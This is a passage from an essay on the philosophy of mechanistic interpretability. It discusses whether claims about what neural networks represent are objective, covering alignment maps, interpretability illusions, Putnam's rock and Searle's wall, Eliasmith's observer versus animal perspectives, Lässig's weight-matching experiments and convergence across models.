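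The objection to allowing only linear maps is that this assumes what the test was supposed to establish. If a researcher finds the variable with a linear map, she has learned that the network fits the algorithm, provided it stores information linearly. If she doesn't find it, the network may follow another algorithm, or it may follow this one and store the variable nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks represent some concepts nonlinearly. Their own results incline them towards the linear hypothesis, but they say they cannot turn this intuition into an argument. In their experiments, linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the answer right, so even a linear map can learn part of the task.

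Othello-GPT supports both sides. A researcher who insisted on linear decoders would have been right to try another feature after the poor results for colour. But she could also rescue the linear hypothesis this way in many other cases, because squaring a distance, or combining a disc's colour with whose turn it is, produces a new feature that may be linearly decodable even if the original was not. The hypothesis is testable only if something other than the probe's success limits which features she may try.

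A compromise is to report how complex a map must be to succeed, much as description length takes a probe's complexity into account. In the 410-million-weight model, a nonlinear map with eight layers succeeded throughout training, while maps with one or two layers succeeded only later, so training reduced the complexity the map needed. This comparison doesn't require deciding which map is correct, although Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy. They advise using linear maps when there is independent reason to think that the feature is linear.

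### Directions that mislead

Linear maps have a problem of their own. Makelov and colleagues (2024) warned that swapping a subspace, meaning the part of a state that lies along a few chosen directions, can create an "interpretability illusion". A network with three units shows how a swap can mislead. Its first unit holds $Y$, but the next layer ignores it. Its second unit is 0 for every input. Its third unit also holds $Y$, and the network outputs 1 if

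$$u_3 + 2u_2 > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

On ordinary inputs the second unit contributes nothing and the output is $Y$. Now swap the part of the state that lies along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units. The swap adds $(Y_s-Y_b)/2$ to each of them, so the left side of the inequality becomes

$$Y_b + 2\cdot\frac{Y_s-Y_b}{2} = Y_s.$$

The output is now the source's value of $Y$ for every pair of inputs, and the researcher concludes that the network stores $Y$ in this direction. But the direction combines a unit that no later part of the network uses with a unit that never varies in ordinary operation. $Y$ ordinarily reaches the output only through the third unit. The swap worked because the first unit supplied the source's value and changing the second unit changed the output.

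One clue is that the swap sets the second unit to $\tfrac{1}{2}$ or $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, although it is otherwise always 0. Another is that swapping the first two units one at a time would have changed nothing. Neither clue is decisive, because many legitimate interventions produce unusual states, and single-unit swaps can also fail when a variable really is spread over several units.

Wu and colleagues (2024) dispute the charge of illusion in a reply, and the disagreement is partly about which directions are suspect. In the same network, the direction $(1,0,1)/\sqrt{2}$ includes an ignored unit, but swapping along it also transfers $Y$ through the third unit, which carries $Y$ on every ordinary run. Rejecting every direction with an ignored component would therefore reject some good explanations. To tell the two directions apart, a researcher has to trace how each swap reaches the output and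 compare that route with the one used when nobody intervenes.

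## Whether such claims are objective

Researchers got different answers about Othello-GPT when they changed the labels, and different answers about alignment when they changed the kind of map. Such results suggest that what a network carries information about is subjective. Whether it is subjective involves three separate questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether a claim is definitely true or false once someone has fixed the feature, the decoder and the inputs. The second is whether facts about the network support one choice of these over the alternatives. The third is whether the choice depends on what the interpreter wants to know.

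### Relative facts

Claims about usable information are subject-relative, since each is true only with respect to a family of decoders, but they don't depend on anyone's opinion. If the coins are fair, linear probes with a logistic output extract 0 bits about $Y$ from network A, and two-layer probes extract 1 bit. Speed is relative in the same way. A passenger sitting in a train moves at 100 km/h relative to the track and at 0 km/h relative to the train. Anyone can check both speeds, but a statement of either is incomplete unless it says what the speed is relative to. Similarly, how much Dretske's receiver learns from a shell depends on what she already knows, which is a fact about her.

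The comparison with velocity has limits. At everyday speeds, if a second frame moves at speed $u$ relative to the first, a velocity $v$ in the first frame becomes

$$v' = v - u$$

in the second. Someone who knows a velocity in one frame can therefore work it out in every other. No formula converts the score of one family of decoders into the score of another. The 0 bits that linear probes extract from network A leave open whether two-layer probes would extract nothing or the full bit. Mutual information is the closest thing to a quantity that is the same in every frame, but it is also the same at every injective layer, which makes it uninformative for most purposes.

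Networks also differ from steady motion in a way that favours objectivity. Physics has no preferred frame for steady motion, but a network's later layers take its earlier states as input, which may make one decoder preferred. Even where there is no preferred frame or decoder, an interest in one frame does not affect the velocity in that frame. A conductor walking down a train has the same speed relative to the seats whether or not she cares about it.

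### Whether a rock runs every program

The most radical doubts about objectivity concern computation in general. As Shagrir recounts, Hilary Putnam (1988) offered a proof that every ordinary open physical system realises every *finite automaton*, an abstract machine with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them. For example, an automaton might pass through the states P, Q, P, Q in four seconds. A rock that exchanges heat and light with its surroundings is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so in those four seconds it passes through four different states, $r_1$ to $r_4$. If we define P as "$r_1$ or $r_3$" and Q as "$r_2$ or $r_4$", the rock also passes through P, Q, P, Q.

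If the argument works, showing that a network follows some algorithm is trivial, because a rock follows it too. John Searle made a similar claim. According to *Searle's Wall* (2013), he held that the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program.

Preston separates this argument from one that Searle considered deeper. In the latter, Searle argues that computation is defined in terms of symbols, but physics has no category of symbols, so somebody has to assign them. Endicott (2020), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, quotes Searle's conclusion that syntactic states "do not even exist except in the eyes of the beholder". Searle did not extend this conclusion to minds. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he holds that minds have intrinsic content, which a program cannot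 supply because it is purely formal.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's proof fails. An automaton's rules also specify what would happen in other circumstances, such as which state would follow P if a different input arrived. The definitions of P and Q above cover only the four states that the rock passed through. If someone had kicked the rock after two seconds, it would have entered a state with no label. Requiring the right behaviour in other circumstances still lets in some trivial cases, such as a rock with a clock and a dial attached. Chalmers therefore ties implementation to automata whose states have several components, and requires a separate part of the physical system for each component. Very few systems meet this standard for any given automaton.

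Interchange interventions test the same kind of counterfactual, since they show what the network would output if one part of its state were different. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that even this test is too weak when the alignment map is unrestricted. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts would exclude the map that made network C appear to compute an XOR, because that map spreads $W$ over both units, one of which already stands for $K$. But it would also exclude many real cases. A network may store two variables, each in a direction that involves every unit, so that neither has its own part of the network.

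Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies to Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's. Over a finite period, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, the sequence of states it passes through when running one program on one input. Bishop thereby concedes the main point for claims about networks, because those claims concern many inputs. A researcher who says that a unit tracks the part of speech expects it to do so in sentences she hasn't tried. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* adds that a list of consecutive whole numbers would serve as well as Putnam's rock. One can match step 1 of any computation with the number 1, step 2 with the number 2, and so on, but this only lists the steps.

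These replies leave a more modest problem unsolved. Shagrir points out that one system may implement several different complex automata at once. A simple illustration is a gate with two inputs, each of which can be low, medium or high. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

| What counts as 0 | What counts as 1 | What the gate computes |
|---|---|---|
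| Low or medium | High | AND |
| Low | Medium or high | OR |

Both descriptions of the gate are right for every possible input, so counterfactuals give no reason to prefer one over the other. "The gate computes AND" is either true or false once someone has specified which levels count as 1, but nothing inside the gate determines which levels those are.

*Searle's Wall* argues that if Searle's reasoning were sound, a parallel argument about motion would lead to a conclusion nobody accepts. It also argues that his treatment of computation implies that an ordinary personal computer runs no programs. The gate supports a weaker conclusion than Searle's. Somebody has to choose a labelling, but most labellings are wrong. For example, no way of dividing the three levels into 0 and 1 makes this gate compute XOR.

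### Patterns that are there to be found

Daniel Dennett's *interpretivism* holds that what people find by interpreting a system can still be real. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than an item-by-item list, even if nobody has found that description. On this view, beliefs are patterns in behaviour that let an observer predict what someone will do without following every physical detail. Two observers can pick out different patterns in the same behaviour, and accept different amounts of error, without either being mistaken.

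Network B's unit passes this test. Listing its values on 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 bits. Someone who already knows $Y$ needs to record only where the unit differs from it, which takes about 469 bits, plus a few more to state the rule. The saving of roughly 531 bits makes "the unit tracks $Y$" a real pattern. If the unit held random noise, knowing $Y$ would save nothing.

Compression does not solve the disjunction problem, however. In the earlier example of the face unit, half the photographs show faces, a tenth show electrical outlets, and the unit responds to both. If we describe it as a face detector, we must also record which of the other photographs it responds to, which takes an average of 0.361 bits per photograph. Describing it as a detector of faces or outlets removes the need for this record. If adding "or outlet" lengthens the description by 20 bits, the longer description still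 gives a shorter total once there are at least 56 photographs.

An interpretivist can reply by taking more of the network's behaviour into account. Suppose the network also fills in missing parts of photographs, and whenever the unit responds to an outlet, the network draws a chin underneath. Of the two descriptions, "it takes this for a face" and "it detects a face or an outlet", only the first predicts the chin. Anyone can also confirm that the chin is a mistake by checking the original photograph. With a classifier that only answers "face" or "no face", there is much less behaviour to predict, and there may be no further basis for choosing between the two descriptions.

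The account must also specify an observer, because Finzi and colleagues' experiment with rule 54 showed that the best description depends on how much computing the observer can do. As with usable information, the answer is relative to the observer but not a matter of taste.

### Content that serves an explanation

Pragmatists about content give the interpreter's purposes a larger role. In Frances Egan's version, a theory of a mechanism specifies the mathematical function the mechanism computes, which is a fact about the mechanism. Statements such as "it detects edges" are a gloss that the theorist adds to connect the mathematics to what she wants to explain. For the frog, "food" is a useful gloss for explaining how frogs survive, and "small, dark, moving thing" is better for explaining why they snap at pellets. There doesn't have to be a further fact about which one the frog's brain state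 really means.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* applies a similar idea to how researchers divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without supposing that one of these levels is the real one, and the paper questions the assumption that networks have a single true decomposition. Sparse autoencoders with larger dictionaries split features into finer ones. Many researchers regard this splitting as a defect, but it may be harmless if there is no single correct level. The paper recommends judging a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding, and predicts that different decompositions will suit different goals.

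An interpreter's interests can affect an explanation without affecting the facts it has to fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that the best explanation of a network depends on the concepts the interpreter already has and on what she wants to do, since steering a model crudely requires less precision than guaranteeing its behaviour. They point out that even unsupervised methods rely on theory, because anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are sparse and linear. But they are also realists, who think a network has features of its own that an explanation can get right or wrong.

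Pragmatism is compatible with realism. An operator who wants an alarm for a hidden trigger decides that a probe's accuracy is what matters to her, but her decision doesn't make the probe accurate. The two views conflict only if the pragmatist adds that nothing about the network could favour one interpretation over another, even after we have the results of every prediction and intervention.

### The observer's perspective and the animal's

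The part of the system that reads the state is the best candidate for something that could favour one description. Eliasmith (2005), in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*, argues for starting there. Neuroscientists usually present a known stimulus $s$, record the response $r$ and estimate $p(r\mid s)$, the probability of each response given the stimulus. Eliasmith calls this the *observer's perspective*. An animal has only the response and must infer the stimulus, so the relevant quantity from the *animal's perspective* is $p(s\mid r)$, the probability of each stimulus given the response.

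An observer who uses information the animal lacks can miss the animal's errors. Suppose an experimenter shows a monkey a face turned 45 degrees from centre and a neuron responds. She knows the angle, so she reports that the neuron represents a face at 45 degrees. This method always assigns the neuron the true angle, so it can never detect an error. But the lighting may have produced a response that more often accompanies a face at 50 degrees. From the animal's perspective, the neuron then falsely represents a face at 50 degrees.

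The two probabilities are connected by Bayes' rule:

$$p(s\mid r)\,p(r) = p(r\mid s)\,p(s).$$

The probability of a response given a stimulus and the probability of a stimulus given a response can be worked out from each other only if one also knows how common the stimuli are. Suppose a unit responds to 90% of faces and to 10% of other photographs. If half of the photographs are faces, a photograph that produces a response has a 90% probability of being a face. If only one in a hundred is a face, the probability falls to about 8% and the best guess becomes "no face", even though the unit hasn't changed. Eliasmith recommends using the frequencies that occur naturally. For a network, these might be the frequencies in its training data or those in its present use, which can differ a great deal.

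Eliasmith's main example is H1, a blowfly neuron that responds to motion and is about four synapses from the light receptors. Researchers tethered a fly and recorded H1 for long enough to estimate how often each velocity occurred together with each number of spikes. The average number of spikes for a given velocity followed an S-shaped curve, but the average velocity for a given number of spikes was close to a straight line. The relation therefore looked simpler when going from spikes to velocity, as the fly must, and a simple decoder would have been enough to read the neuron.

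Eliasmith also proposes a theory of content, the *statistical dependence hypothesis*, which says that a neuron's content is the set of causes that has the highest statistical dependence with its responses across all conditions. For H1 this is horizontal velocity. If an experimenter flashes still objects in quick succession, H1 may respond as though something were moving. The flashes caused the response, but its content is still velocity, so the fly has misrepresented the scene. The hypothesis is vulnerable to the disjunction problem again, because H1's responses depend even more strongly on "velocity or suitable flashes". Eliasmith acknowledges the worry about separating these sets of causes and addresses it elsewhere. Theories that fix content by function would instead appeal to what the neuron evolved to do.

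This contrast gives only limited support to relying on the network's own decoder. A probe estimates the probability of a feature given a state, so by Eliasmith's definition everyone who trains a probe takes the animal's side. The researchers who recorded from the fly's H1 neuron chose velocity as the variable, and their straight line describes the best estimate they could make from the spikes. Interventions are needed to settle whether the fly's later neurons make the same estimate. The argument does show why that question matters, because an explanation of the fly's turning has to rely on what the fly can extract.

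### When a state has several readers

A single state may have many decoders, but an appeal to the network's own decoder assumes there is only one. Eliasmith allows individual neurons and brain areas, as well as whole brains, to have perspectives, and each could decode the same state differently. In a transformer, every later layer can read what an earlier layer added to the residual stream.

The gate with three levels shows how two readers can use the same output differently. Suppose one later unit switches on only when the gate's output is high, and so uses the gate as an AND, while another switches on when the output is medium or high, and so uses it as an OR. Interventions would confirm both uses, so what the output means depends on which unit reads it, but the answer for each unit is definite.

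Similarly, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the language the model named but not the one it wrote in. The parts of the model that name the language and the parts that write in it evidently rely on different aspects of the same states.

To resolve such disagreements, a realist does better to name the reader, just as a physicist names the frame of reference, than to count only one reader in every case. The gate's output carries "both inputs are high" for one unit and "at least one input is above low" for the other. Counting only the final output would make content too coarse. States for "spider" and "scorpion" lead to the same answer when the question is how many legs the animal has, so they would have the same content on that question, although a layer in between may treat them differently. Counting only the next layer can miss how several later layers combine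 what they read. A realist who names the reader gives up the idea that each state has a single content, but can still hold that the network, rather than the interpreter, determines which readings are correct.

Specifying a reader determines which distinctions it makes, but not what to call them. The unit that responds to faces and outlets may have only one reader, which responds the same way to both. A researcher who specifies that reader still has to choose whether to call the feature "face" or "face or outlet".

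### How much the wiring determines

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tries to do without any outside interpreter. The motivation comes from theories of consciousness. A string of bits can be a picture or a piece of music depending on the program that opens it. But if a brain state determines an experience, a state that is the experience of a red square can't also be the experience of a green triangle. Lässig measures the *ambiguity* of a representation $R$ as $H(I\mid R)$, the uncertainty about its interpretation $I$ that remains once $R$ is known, and hypothesizes that relations among the parts of a network can reduce this uncertainty.

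To test it, Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each had ten output units, one per digit. Lässig shuffled the output units and asked whether anyone could tell from the weights alone which unit stood for which digit. The steps were as follows:

1. For each pair of output units, compute the cosine similarity of their incoming weights. This gives a table of ten rows and ten columns.
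2. Average the tables of five networks whose digits are known, to make a reference.
3. For a new network, try all 3,628,800 orders of its ten units, and choose the one whose table is closest to the reference.

| Training | Digits identified by matching | Digits identified by a trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 10% |
| Standard | 38% | about 25% |
| With dropout | 100% | about 75% |

Chance is 10%, and the dropout rate was 20% of the hidden units. The trained networks recognised digits about equally well with and without it, so a network can be good at a task while its wiring leaves the interpretation open. Lässig converts accuracy into a limit on ambiguity. If matching is right with probability $q$ among $n$ classes, it removes at least

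$$1 - \frac{h(q) + (1-q)\log_2(n-1)}{\log_2 n}$$

of the uncertainty, where $h(q)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. This is all of it for the dropout networks but only 12% for the standard ones.

The pattern was different for input units. A decoder that had to work out from the weights how far each input unit was from the centre of the image did better on standard networks ($R^2$ of 0.844) than on dropout networks (0.695). Dropout therefore doesn't always make wiring less ambiguous. Lässig does not know what caused the difference.

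Lässig anticipates the objection that the matching procedure is itself an outside decoder, and replies that it discovers structure in the networks instead of imposing a convention. The results partly support this, since matching also worked across networks with different hidden layers, which it would not do if the code were arbitrary. But the procedure shows only that a unit occupies the same place among its neighbours as the "3" units in the reference networks. Concluding that the unit stands for 3 still depends on Lässig's prior knowledge of what the reference units stood for.

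The relations alone can't identify what each unit represents when they are symmetrical. With only two output units, the table contains a single similarity, which stays the same when the units are swapped, and accuracy was exactly at chance. Accuracy rose as Lässig included more units. Even a table without symmetries would fit any other ten categories that resembled one another in the same pattern. Lässig reports that a decoder could tell from the weights whether a dropout network had trained on digits or on pictures of clothing 99.8% of the time, but these are only two of the many sets of categories that ten units could represent. Lässig accepts that the experiment measures ambiguity within a known context. A decoder trained on many kinds of network might remove that limitation, but nobody has built one.

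### Whether success would be a miracle

A well-known argument for believing in electrons is that it would be a miracle for physics to predict so much if nothing like them existed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this *no-miracles argument* twice, first with a neural network in place of the scientific theory. They argue that a network's accurate predictions about new data would be a miracle if its internal states did not at least roughly correspond to things in the world. They conclude that a network that generalises contains an *ur-explanation*, an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and that this account is unique.

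They then replace the theory with the researcher's explanation. If the explanation successfully predicts the internal states at every layer, and those states pass Harding's tests of information, use and misrepresentation, it would again be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation. If this is right, researchers should be realists about features, and a claim that a state represents something can be correct regardless of anyone's interests.

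Bas van Fraassen replied to the original no-miracles argument that scientists discard theories that fail, so the success of the survivors needs no further explanation. Gradient descent likewise moves away from weights that predict badly. This selection explains why a trained network does well on its training data. The no-miracles argument is strongest when the network also does well on new data, and selection is a less convincing explanation there because training never selected for that success.

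But a network can generalise successfully without the features a person would expect. It might use many local rules, each accurate in a narrow range of cases, as Othello-GPT partly seems to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some networks memorise answers or use collections of faulty heuristics, and claim only that some learn genuine algorithms.

The second use of the argument is weaker, because interpretability researchers know of ordinary ways for a wrong explanation to succeed. For example, nonlinear alignment maps matched an algorithm perfectly on untrained networks that could not do the task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test is stricter because it requires predictions of the states at every layer, but it still has to limit how much computation the mapping from explanation to states may do. Uniqueness is even harder to defend, because two sums of dictionary features can reproduce the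 same state exactly but describe its contents differently.

How far success supports an explanation also depends on how many wrong ones researchers try. Suppose 1 in 100 candidate explanations is roughly right, and a test passes 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The share of passing explanations that are right is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16.$$

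Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention that an earlier formal version of the no-miracles argument overlooked such base rates, and they concede that the tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak.

### Agreement between separate models

Huh and colleagues (2024) reported that separately trained models converge on similar internal states. If different people trained the models, the similarity would not depend on one interpreter, which would support the view that such claims are objective. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the no-miracles argument could explain the convergence, since better predictors would all be approaching the structure of whatever produces the data.

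One measure that Huh and colleagues used compares neighbourhoods. For an input $x$, let $N_1(x)$ be the $k$ other inputs whose states are closest to that of $x$ in the first model, and $N_2(x)$ the same for the second model. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

$$m = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{|N_1(x)\cap N_2(x)|}{k}\right].$$

Two networks can carry the same information and still get a low score. Network A holds $K$ and $Y$ XOR $K$, and network C holds $Y$ and $K$, so each network's state determines the input. With four possible inputs and $k=2$, the networks share one of the two neighbours of each input, so they score 1/2. Neighbours picked at random would score 2/3 on average. A high score is therefore evidence of a shared format, which mutual information doesn't measure.

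Landau and Keren object that shared similarities don't determine what the states are about, and this objection applies even to a perfect score. Lässig's results fit the objection. Networks whose units had more similar neighbourhoods were easier to match, but matching still required a network with known labels.

Large models may also converge because they train on much of the same text and have similar designs. If many books arrange the signs of the zodiac by temperament, models trained on those books will probably agree on the arrangement, and their agreement will be evidence about the books. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves cite evidence that people and models do not always share concepts. If so, agreement among models would be a reason to think that some features don't depend on the interpreter, but she might not have words for those features.

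### What would count against each position

Searle's deeper argument rests on the claim that physics has no category of symbols, and no experiment on a network bears on that claim. The triviality argument is easier to test, because it is unconvincing wherever reasonable limits on the mapping leave only a few algorithms that fit a network. In some of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the match under linear maps was poor early in training and improved as the model learned the task, which would be surprising if every network implemented every algorithm.

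It would be a problem for interpretivism if two descriptions predicted all of a network's behaviour equally briefly and equally well, but one was plainly mistaken. Some offer the randomly generated copy of the face network as an example. The two copies behave identically, so anyone who thinks that only the trained copy can mistake an outlet for a face has to reject interpretivism. Interpretivists take this as a reason to doubt the intuition that the copies differ.

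Pragmatism would be harder to defend if one decomposition of a network were best for every purpose, including steering, forecasting and guarantees, because the purposes would no longer explain why it was the right one to use. The evidence so far favors pragmatism, since different dictionaries suit different tasks, but present methods may be too crude to find a decomposition that suits them all.

Realists who rely on the network's own readers need those readers to be reasonably stable. If a later layer read one feature from a state on some inputs and an unrelated feature on others, with no rule connecting the two, then "what this layer reads" would not determine what the state represents. The argument from convergence can be tested more directly, by training models of different designs on data that describe the same world but share no text or images. If the similarity between models disappeared,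 it must have come from the shared data or design.
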